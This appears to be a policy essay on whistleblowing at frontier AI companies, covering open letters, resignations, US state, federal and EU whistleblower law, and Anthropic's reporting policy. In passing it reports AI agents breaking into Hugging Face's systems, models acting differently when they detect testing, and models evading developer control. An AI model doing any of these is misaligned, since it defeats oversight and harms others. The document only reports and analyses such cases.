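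If an engineer publishes the prompts that get a model past its safeguards, attackers can use them the same day. Test results may also contain trade secrets, which could help a competitor or a foreign government and give the company grounds to sue her. De George weighs only the harm that the product will do, but she should also count the harm that her disclosure could do. She can often tell the public who ran a test, when they ran it, what limit the model exceeded and what managers decided, without revealing the method. She can then give the method to someone who needs it to fix the problem or check her claim, such as the company's security team or a regulator.

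### New facts and opinions

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists non-public information among the usual elements of whistleblowing. Much of what AI staff have published contains little such information. An engineer who writes that her company is moving too fast is giving an opinion, though her job makes it worth hearing. If she reveals that managers released a model after it failed a test, she is disclosing a fact that outsiders can investigate without trusting her judgement.

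Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, mostly offered opinion. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, which carries a CNN report, notes that his concerns were not new. But he also made a factual claim, that his former colleagues earnestly believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company, publicly confirmed that they take the possibility seriously and put the chance at under 10 per cent over the next decade. He added that Anthropic's own risk report acknowledges the concern but says present AI is unlikely to gain that sort of power.

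Opinions like these can become distorted as people repeat them. A month later, Financial Express reported that Anthropic had warned of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. This may be a garbled version of Hubinger's personal estimate, which was lower.

The same newspaper reports that critics call such warnings unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. They have a point about long-range forecasts. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, has put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent, and no observation next month could show that the true figure is 5 per cent. But governments also plan for wars and pandemics based on forecasts that nobody can test in advance, and waiting for the outcome would defeat the purpose of the warning.

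Insiders have made other claims that outsiders could test. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI said in September 2026 that models increasingly detect when people are watching them, which makes their behaviour in tests a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. Researchers can check this by varying the signs that a model is being tested. The critics' objection is therefore a good reason for an engineer to include checkable facts in her warning, but it does not justify ignoring the facts she does include.

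### Open letters and their results

Google employees had an early success with joint protest in 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but dropped that pledge in February 2025.

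A similar letter failed in 2026. Lau and Frame (2026) report in *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than 600 Google employees urged Pichai to reject classified military work, arguing that the broad contract language left few enforceable limits on the use of Google's AI. In early May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google and OpenAI, for "lawful operational use" of their systems on highly classified networks.

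Staff had also tried to coordinate across companies. After Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter saying that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies made agreements with the Pentagon anyway. A company that refuses while seven others accept gives up revenue and probably changes little about what the military can do, which may be why Google's managers were harder to persuade than in 2018.

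The thirteen signatories of the *Right to Warn* letter of June 2024 objected to confidentiality agreements that kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, and wanted protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. These demands were easier for an employer to meet than cancelling a contract or delaying a model. OpenAI had already promised a few weeks earlier not to enforce its non-disparagement agreements.

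*Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, had far more signatories and addressed the government rather than the employers. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi counted 1,224 signatories the next day, and by September there were nearly 1,400. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), their main request is for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories want to be able to slow development if it ever becomes necessary. They do not request an immediate slowdown in the letter.

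Senior executives signed the letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that month, and that Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". An engineer takes little risk by signing a letter that her chief executive agrees with. The companies' support also makes it harder to tell how much the staff changed their employers' minds.

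The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* summarises an Axios report based on more than 20 interviews in November. It describes a split between ordinary researchers and executives over how fast to go, and says that both companies continued to develop more powerful systems. Some interviewees wanted to pause the training of new models. They worried mainly about unreleased models, which the public could not examine.

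### When the law protects a joint protest

The US National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids employers to punish employees, whether or not they have a union, for acting together for "mutual aid or protection". A protest generally has to concern their interests as employees to be protected, such as their pay, safety at work or treatment by managers. The Act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, so a team leader may have no protection for signing the same letter as her staff.

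A letter against confidentiality agreements or retaliation probably falls within the Act. A letter about military customers is harder to bring within it, because the signatories object to what the company sells and to whom. They would have a better argument if they could connect the objection to their own work, for example if managers were moving engineers onto weapons projects against their will.

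Employees can also lose protection because of how they protest. In 1939 the Supreme Court held that an employer could dismiss workers who had occupied its factory, even though the employer had broken labour law. In 1953 it ruled against television technicians fired for handing out leaflets that attacked the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. Engineers who want to publicly call their company's model unsafe should ask a labour lawyer about the second case first.

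Employees who protest publicly can lose their jobs without changing the company's decision, as happened at Google over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024 employees who opposed the contract held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine of them. Google kept the contract and dismissed 28 people the next day and more in the following week, about 50 in all by the organisers' count. The company said they had disrupted colleagues' work. The organisers said some of them had only been standing nearby, and dismissed workers filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board.

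The Maven signatories sent a letter, and the Nimbus protesters occupied an executive's office, so the two groups took different legal risks. But Google had also become less willing to debate its choice of customers with staff. An engineer can't assume that her employer will tolerate a protest because it tolerated one several years ago.

### Leaving or staying

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman described two basic responses to a failing organisation. Members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He worried that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, so the organisation loses its best critics. A safety team could decline in this way, because each resignation would make it easier for managers to ignore the people who remain.

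David Robinson gave up considerable inside influence when he resigned from OpenAI. In more than three years there, he had helped to draft its framework for handling dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. After resigning, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". A current employee would have trouble publishing that sentence and keeping her job. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him describing his colleagues as smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". His complaint was about the culture they worked in, and he may have thought he could describe it more freely from outside. But he will have no part in the safety report for the next launch, and his knowledge of OpenAI will gradually go out of date.

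Coxon, who was 27 and fairly junior, had less influence to lose. He accused the AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and his post drew attention after Hubinger, a more senior colleague, said publicly that he was right. Coxon could speak without worrying about his job, and Hubinger's agreement carried the authority of someone who still had his. Dario Amodei later published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, an idea President Trump dismissed as a "hoax". Amodei had often warned of the dangers before, so it isn't clear how much the researchers' exchange influenced him.

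Hubinger's choice also had a drawback, because he continued to work for a company that he believes has no plan for controlling superintelligence. He can answer that its alignment research needs people who will admit this. Other senior staff have also voiced concerns without resigning. Two days before the CNN report on Coxon, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control them. Executives have more freedom to say such things than most of their employees.

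Neither company disputed that the technology is dangerous when it replied to the resignations. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had "always been transparent" about the risks and built models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. OpenAI said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Altman's statement that the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause training partly supports this. Neither reply addresses Robinson's main charge, that the companies discover their mistakes only after making them.

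Resigning can also have unwanted effects. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial growth ahead of safety. This let them run a company their own way, but it also gave OpenAI a strong competitor, which probably makes it harder for either company to slow down alone.

Theories of whistleblowing differ on whether resigning is enough. For Davis, an engineer who resigns stops contributing to the wrong, which may fulfil her duty. For De George, a quiet resignation does nothing to reduce the danger. Ceva and Bocchiola tie the duty to her position, which suggests that she should report before she leaves it. Reporting while still employed also lets her check her facts with colleagues and see whether anyone acts on her report.

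The on-call engineer should usually report before she resigns. If her job now requires her to take part in something plainly wrong, she should refuse that work at once, and resign if the company will not accept her refusal. If she is only worried, she can do more good by staying as long as somebody listens to her. People who stay to keep their influence can easily overestimate it, especially if they have unvested shares, so she could write down now what she expects to change and by when, for example that the company will restore the missing logs by the end of March, and show the note to a friend who doesn't work there.

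## What the law protects and what employers can forbid

An engineer who reports a concern before she resigns still relies on her employer for her salary, unvested shares and perhaps her visa. Whether the company can lawfully punish her depends on where she works, what she reports and whom she tells. The law usually protects engineers less for refusing an order than for reporting one.

Suppose the on-call engineer refuses on Friday evening to cut off the model's users, and a colleague does it instead. Suppose also that a state regulation, invented for this example, requires software suppliers to give hospitals 30 days' notice before withdrawing anything the hospitals use to treat patients. On Monday the engineer reports the order to the state attorney general because she believes it broke this regulation. Her belief is reasonable, since she has read the regulation and it seems to apply. But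 the company did nothing illegal, because another chapter exempts withdrawals that a federal agency has ordered. A week later the company fires her.

She needs a rule like this because the laws that protect refusal mostly protect people who decline to take part in a violation, so she has to name a law that the company would break by carrying out the order. Believing that the government exceeded its powers isn't enough, because a company can usually obey an invalid demand without breaking the law, just as a shop can close early because an inspector wrongly told it to.

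### How the main laws compare

The last row of this table describes a bill that Congress has not passed.

| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | To whom | Belief needed | Main remedies | Is refusal protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers' staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | Reasonable cause | Lawsuit, court order while the case continues, legal fees | No |
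| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees generally | Violations of statutes, rules or regulations | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Reasonable cause | Lawsuit, penalty of up to $10,000, legal fees | Yes, if the act would really be illegal |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, some contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors; public bodies, normally after an effort to tell the employer | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, back pay, penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages | Yes, on a reasonable belief |
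| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees generally | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to staff or the public | Government agencies, supervisors, company officers | Good faith | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal fees | Yes, on a good-faith belief that the act would be illegal |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, shareholders, job applicants | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Internal channels, authorities, sometimes the public | Reasonable grounds | Set by each country; the employer must disprove retaliation | Not expressly |
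| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses, federal violations, poor responses to danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | No |

### California

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It protects only a "covered employee", whom Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include a theft of model weights that leads to injury or damage, and a loss of control that hurts someone. An on-call engineer who would have to respond to a theft of the weights seems to qualify, but the company could argue that an engineer who only keeps the servers running does not. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the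 term's scope ambiguous.

A covered employee can report a danger even if nobody has broken a law, but the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

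LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* discusses an earlier draft with a threshold of 100 people, but its main criticism still applies to the enacted text. In LawAI's example, an employee who reported that a model gave terrorists extremely good advice on conventional explosives could have no protection, however many people might die, because conventional explosives are not on the list.

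The law also limits who can receive a protected report. The relevant section of the Labor Code, as reproduced by the legal reference site FindLaw, covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with authority to investigate, but not reports to a newspaper. Large developers must also provide an internal process for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

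SB 53 does not protect the on-call engineer in the example. Cutting off users is not one of the three kinds of model behaviour in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

The engineer has a stronger claim under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute, which covers reports of almost any violation of law. *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)* (Ettinger, 2025) describes the case of Contreras, whose employer fired him after he accused it of violating the Equal Pay Act by paying colleagues more for similar work. The Act covers only pay gaps based on sex, race or ethnicity, so he was wrong about the law, but in December 2025 the appeals court held that it was enough that he reasonably believed his employer had broken it. Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief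 Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California* adds that an employee can't rely on a law that doesn't exist. Contreras had misread a real statute, much as the engineer misread the notice regulation, so her Monday report is probably a protected disclosure.

The engineer's refusal on Friday probably isn't protected. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a county health official said he had refused to approve septic systems for homeowners rebuilding after a wildfire because he thought the approvals broke the plumbing code. A jury awarded him almost $300,000, but the California Court of Appeal reversed the verdict, holding that an employee who refuses must show that the act would actually have violated a specific law. The code allowed exceptions after a fire, and the official had not shown that these approvals went beyond them. The engineer overlooked an exemption, so she would lose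 for much the same reason.

The court also held that the county's own rebuilding guidelines were not rules for this purpose, so the law did not protect refusing to breach them. A large AI developer's published safety framework differs from those guidelines because SB 53 requires the developer to comply with it, so breaching the framework breaches state law. An engineer who refuses an order to release a model before a test that the framework requires may therefore have a good claim, if the framework is specific enough for a judge to find a breach.

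An engineer in California can improve her legal position by explaining a refusal when she makes it. If she tells her manager, "I think this breaks the hospital notice rule", she has made a report to a person with authority over her, which the statute protects even if she is wrong. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that such a report counts even when the recipient already knows the facts. If the company fires her, it will argue that it did so because of the refusal, not the report. She would then have to show that the report contributed to her dismissal, and the company would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her for the refusal alone. The company may succeed if the refusal caused serious trouble, but would find this harder if a colleague did the job ten minutes later.

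### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An early draft had a section on whistleblowers, but the enacted law does not, so staff rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to employers in every industry.

Section 740 is broader than either California law. It covers employees who reasonably believe that their employer is breaking a law or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends this danger standard for AI because it doesn't depend on how the harm would happen. An employee who reported the explosives model could rely on that standard.

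The New York law also protects someone who objects to such conduct or refuses to take part in it, and its wording applies the reasonable-belief standard to refusals too. A New York engineer who refused to cut off the hospitals and then reported the order could therefore be protected for both acts, despite her mistake. She must normally make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before going to a public body, so her report on Monday might not be protected unless she had first told her manager about the suspected breach. However, she might be protected even without giving notice, because suddenly withdrawing a tool that hospitals use could itself endanger health. She has two years to sue.

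Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An employee who knows her company has misled its auditors will therefore have a breach of state law to report, and she can rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act for protection. LawAI points out that the Act covers all employees in Illinois and protects anyone who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger.

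The Illinois Act also protects refusal if the employee believes in good faith that taking part would break a state or federal law. The engineer who misread the notice rule should therefore be protected for both her report and her refusal. If she had refused only because she thought the cut-off was dangerous, that clause would not cover her refusal, although her report of the danger would still be protected.

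Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where an engineer who refuses an order in good faith but is wrong about the law has less protection than she would at the same company's New York office.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of a long list of EU laws, which has included the AI Act since August 2, 2026. Before then, someone who reported a breach of the AI Act might have had protection only if the breach also involved an area such as product safety or data protection. Each member state has its own law carrying out the directive, so details such as compensation differ by country.

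The directive covers contractors, shareholders, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe, when she reports, that her information is true and falls within the directive's scope. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating it, which could help an employee whose company has found a loophole. If the employer punishes her after she reports, it must prove that it had another reason.

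Europe also protects public disclosure in some circumstances. Someone who has reported to the authorities and seen no appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months, can go to the press and stay protected. She can go to the press at once if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. None of the American laws in the table offers this protection.

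The EU Whistleblower Directive probably wouldn't protect an engineer in Dublin who reported a breach of a hospital notice rule, because national rules of that kind aren't on its list of covered laws. If she mistakenly reported a breach of the AI Act because she had misread one of its duties, the directive would protect her. The directive has no clause on refusing an order. But if she were dismissed for refusing one, she could still challenge the dismissal under national employment law, since European employers generally need a valid reason to dismiss someone, unlike American employers with at-will staff.

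### The federal bill

No single federal law protects all private-sector whistleblowers in the United States. Congress has passed separate laws for industries such as railways and food. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders or a violation of securities rules. To qualify, an engineer who reports a dangerous model needs to connect the danger to something the company told investors.

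The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill part of this gap. Section 2 defines what people may report. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An "AI violation" is either an AI-related breach of federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The section also protects former employees and independent contractors.

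Section 3(a) forbids employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise punishing someone for a lawful report. The report can go to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The person reporting needs only a reasonable belief that the problem exists.

Under section 3(b), an engineer enforces the right by first complaining to the Labor Department, under procedures borrowed from a law for airline workers. Those procedures give her 90 days to file. She could easily miss that deadline because the bill also contains a six-year limit, which applies only to the later lawsuit. If the department has not decided within 180 days, she can sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury. If she wins, she gets her job back with double back pay and damages. Under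 section 3(c), no contract can waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The Senate referred it to the committee on health, education and labour, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman to support it, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and a sponsor will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers by then, according to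 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Three of the bill's six original Senate sponsors are Democrats, so the change of control will not necessarily hurt it.

The bill would give the on-call engineer little help. It does not protect refusal. Her report concerned a state notice rule, and the bill covers only federal law, though it would have protected the report if the rule had been federal. She could try to argue that the company failed to respond to a danger, but the bill covers danger from developing, deploying or using an AI system, and the danger to the hospitals came from losing one.

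Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to fix such gaps. Their analysis, which AIWI published in July, proposes protecting anyone who refuses an instruction that she reasonably believes would break federal law or a state law on AI. They cite the protection that federal employees already have, but that protection is narrower. It covers an order that "would require" a violation, which is closer to California's rule than to New York's. The proposal would therefore give AI engineers a stronger right to refuse than federal employees have. Its supporters should argue for that difference openly, and they have a case, since AI law is new and even careful people will misread it.

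They also want to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". They think a whistleblower would have to show both the danger and the company's poor response, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. This probably overstates the burden, because the bill protects a whistleblower who reasonably believes the response was inadequate. The wording is a bigger problem for an engineer who reports early. If she tells her manager about a danger on the day she finds it, the company has not yet had time to respond badly, so she may have no protection, even though most companies would want her to report it then.

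The bill doesn't clearly protect outside evaluators from retaliation by the company whose models they test, because they work for a separate organisation. Companies let these independent organisations test models before release, often through unpaid partnerships. If a tester discovered that a company had reported only its favourable results, the company might punish her by pressing her employer to take her off the project. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

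State law matters more each year, as California, New York and Illinois add duties that federal law does not impose. A researcher who tells a federal agency that her employer has broken California's SB 53 would have no protection under the federal bill unless the breach also involved a federal violation or a danger. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to cover violations of state AI laws and reports made to state regulators.

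They also propose that the section on back pay explicitly mention shares. Median pay for Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported data, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. The courts have not settled whether double back pay includes shares that had not yet vested. An engineer on that pay would get roughly what she had lost if a court doubled only her cash pay, and twice what she had lost if it doubled the shares too.

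AIWI's publications differ on whether the law should protect whistleblowers who go to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch, in a guide from the same month, advise against such protection because it would be unprecedented in the United States. It would not be entirely unprecedented, because federal employees already have some protection for going to the press. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from long flights. Congress has never extended that protection to private-sector employees in general.

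### The case against broad protection

Companies have good reasons to worry about a law that protects every disclosure. LawAI warns that a competitor could hire an engineer, have her bring model weights or training methods, and claim that this was whistleblowing. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. A public warning about a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it.

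These objections are strong against protecting public disclosure but much weaker against protecting confidential reports to officials. Regulators don't build competing models, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect an engineer who gave secrets to a rival. Officials can still leak or lose information, and a report containing the model's weights would attract thieves, but an engineer seldom needs to include the weights to explain what went wrong.

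A second worry is that managers could no longer manage their staff. An employee who expects to lose her job might make a report to protect herself, and some laws make this more useful. California presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts, and Gitau and colleagues want the same presumption in the federal bill. Members of a safety team also disagree about risk every day. If each disagreement is a protected disclosure, a manager may hesitate to reassign or dismiss anyone who has ever objected to a release.

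Supporters of these laws can reply that a company may still dismiss someone who has made a report if it has an independent reason. The company has to keep honest records and be ready to prove that reason, but a large AI company can bear this burden more easily than an engineer can bear losing her job. The requirement of a "substantial and specific" danger also excludes reports based only on vague unease.

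A dispute at OpenAI shows why the burden of proof matters. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. An employee who has to prove the company's motive will usually lose, because the evidence is in the company's files. But requiring the company to disprove retaliation by clear and convincing evidence may sometimes force it to keep or pay someone who really did mistreat a colleague.

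Protecting mistaken refusals is harder to defend than protecting mistaken reports. A regulator can examine a mistaken report and dismiss it, but a mistaken refusal may leave a dangerous model running for another hour. New York and Illinois have accepted the risk of mistaken refusals for employers in general. Their laws protect the worker's job but don't stop the company from giving the task to someone else.

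### If Congress overrides state law

Congress may also replace some of the state rules. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft would keep state rules on how people use AI, as well as general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. According to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

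California's section 1102.5 applies to every kind of employer, so it would probably survive, as would New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act. SB 53's whistleblower sections are in the Labor Code but apply only to frontier developers, so a company could argue that they fall with the rest of the law. If that argument succeeded, covered employees in California would lose their protection for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Employees in New York would keep theirs, because it comes from section 740 and not the RAISE Act.

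Engineers would also have fewer state violations to report. If SB 53's duty to comply with a published framework disappeared, an engineer who refused to breach the framework would again be in the position of the official in the septic tank case. A federal law with similar duties could restore her claim, since section 1102.5 also covers federal violations. If Congress overrode state laws before it created federal duties and passed a whistleblower act, staff could spend months or years with less protection than they have now.

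In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order can lead to lawsuits and threats to funding, but it can't repeal a state statute, so an engineer should assume that SB 53 applies until a court or Congress decides otherwise.

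### What contracts can forbid

A legal right to report does little for someone who thinks she has signed it away, which is partly why the non-disparagement agreements that OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign were damaging. American courts generally let adults give up their rights by contract, and LawAI explains that they only sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower. An engineer who can't predict how a judge would rule may keep quiet.

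In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. They relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

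Under the rule, the SEC can act against an agreement's wording even if the agreement never silenced anyone. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy technology company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff waive whistleblower rewards. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. It would cover an engineer who reports that her company told investors a model had passed a test it failed, but not one who reports that the model is dangerous if the company has told investors the truth.

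SB 53 similarly bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making the safety reports the law protects or reporting violations under section 1102.5. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to include a rule of this kind. The bill currently lets an employee ignore a waiver after she has reported but doesn't punish the company for putting it in her contract.

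None of this gives an engineer a general right to criticise her employer. A company could still ask her to promise not to disparage it in public, as long as the agreement allows protected reports. Daniel Kokotajlo, who declined to sign OpenAI's agreement, wanted to be able to speak publicly, and SB 53 would not have given him that right. An engineer who receives such a contract should look for the paragraph that lists the exceptions, and ask a lawyer about any duty to notify the company before she speaks to the government.

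### Trade secrets and classified information

Companies can also forbid staff to disclose trade secrets, meaning information that has economic value because it is kept secret. Model weights and training methods usually qualify. An employee who leaks them may face a lawsuit or prosecution. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity if she discloses the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

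If the on-call engineer's report to the attorney general included a trade secret, she would not lose this immunity just because she was mistaken about the notice rule, since the immunity covers reports of "suspected" violations. But section 1102.5 doesn't apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets, so she might be safe from a lawsuit and still lose her retaliation claim. She should leave the secrets out unless the report makes no sense without them.

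The immunity also doesn't clearly cover an engineer who reports a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, because it requires a suspected violation. SB 53 forbids her employer to retaliate for that report, but a company might claim that it was suing to protect its property. Until a court settles this, she should let her lawyer decide how to provide the technical details. The Act doesn't permit her to break into systems for evidence. She may describe what she learned in her normal work but should not use a colleague's password to copy files.

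Separate and much stricter rules apply to classified information. An AI engineer might receive it if her company works for the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, or if an order is based on secret intelligence. Anyone with a security clearance signs an agreement with the government, and giving national defence secrets to someone without authority to receive them can be a crime. The Espionage Act has no exception for people who believe publication serves the public. The federal AI bill would not change this, because it protects only lawful acts.

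An engineer with a clearance can still report, but only through an authorised route. Staff of intelligence contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send a credible complaint to the intelligence committees in Congress. The law also protects staff of other federal contractors who tell an inspector general or a member of Congress about violations connected with the contract, or about a substantial and specific danger to the public. They can still share classified details only with people allowed to see them.

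A manager's mention of national security does not prove that anything is classified. Classified documents normally carry markings, and officials may show them only to people with a clearance and a need to know. If the engineer has no clearance and the letter has no markings, probably only the company's confidentiality rules restrict her, and the whistleblower laws can override those. If she does see markings, she should not photograph the letter or forward it to her own lawyer. She can tell the company's security officer that she has seen it and ask the inspector general's office how to submit a report.

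## Reporting a concern inside an AI company

An engineer whose concern involves nothing classified can usually raise it inside her company. Before she does, she will want to know who reads the report, whether that person learns her name, and what happens if she accuses someone senior. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI can find many of the answers in their companies' published policies.

### Anthropic's policy

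Suppose the engineer works at Anthropic and discovers that a team has deployed a new model without a safeguard that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires. The RSP is Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it calls for stronger safeguards as models become more capable. The RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy explains how to report a breach.

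Anthropic wrote its published whistleblowing policy for employees and board members, but research partners and outside evaluators seem able to use it too, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic has not published the internal policies that cover other misconduct and violations of law. It describes the RSP as voluntary and uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53. Outsiders can therefore read how staff report a breach of the RSP, but probably not how they report a breach of the legally required framework.

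The engineer can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company that runs hotlines for employers. Under the version Anthropic published in December 2025, her report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. If the report concerns that officer's behaviour, it goes to Anthropic's president instead.

The officer should be able to tell quickly whether a missing safeguard matters. But he may have approved the decision an engineer is complaining about, and she may not know that when she files her report. The president is further from the decision but is still an executive, so a report criticising the company's whole leadership has no obvious independent reader.

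Anthropic forbids retaliation and says in the policy that it considers internal reports about its Responsible Scaling Policy legally protected. The AI Whistleblower Initiative wanted to ask the company which law that claim rests on. A breach of a voluntary policy may fall outside California's SB 53. If the engineer's manager demoted her for making such a report, she might have only the company's promise to rely on, and an at-will contract can make that promise hard to enforce.

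The company also promises to check that people follow the policy, through continuous monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI calls Anthropic the first frontier developer to make this commitment publicly, but adds that it has no details of what the company will measure.

Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 and published the new version on March 24. According to its changelog, the revision adds reporting channels, lets employees ask informally whether something might breach the RSP, and aligns the policy with version 3.0 of the RSP. The informal route would suit an engineer who has only heard about the missing safeguard from a colleague and isn't sure the rule applied.

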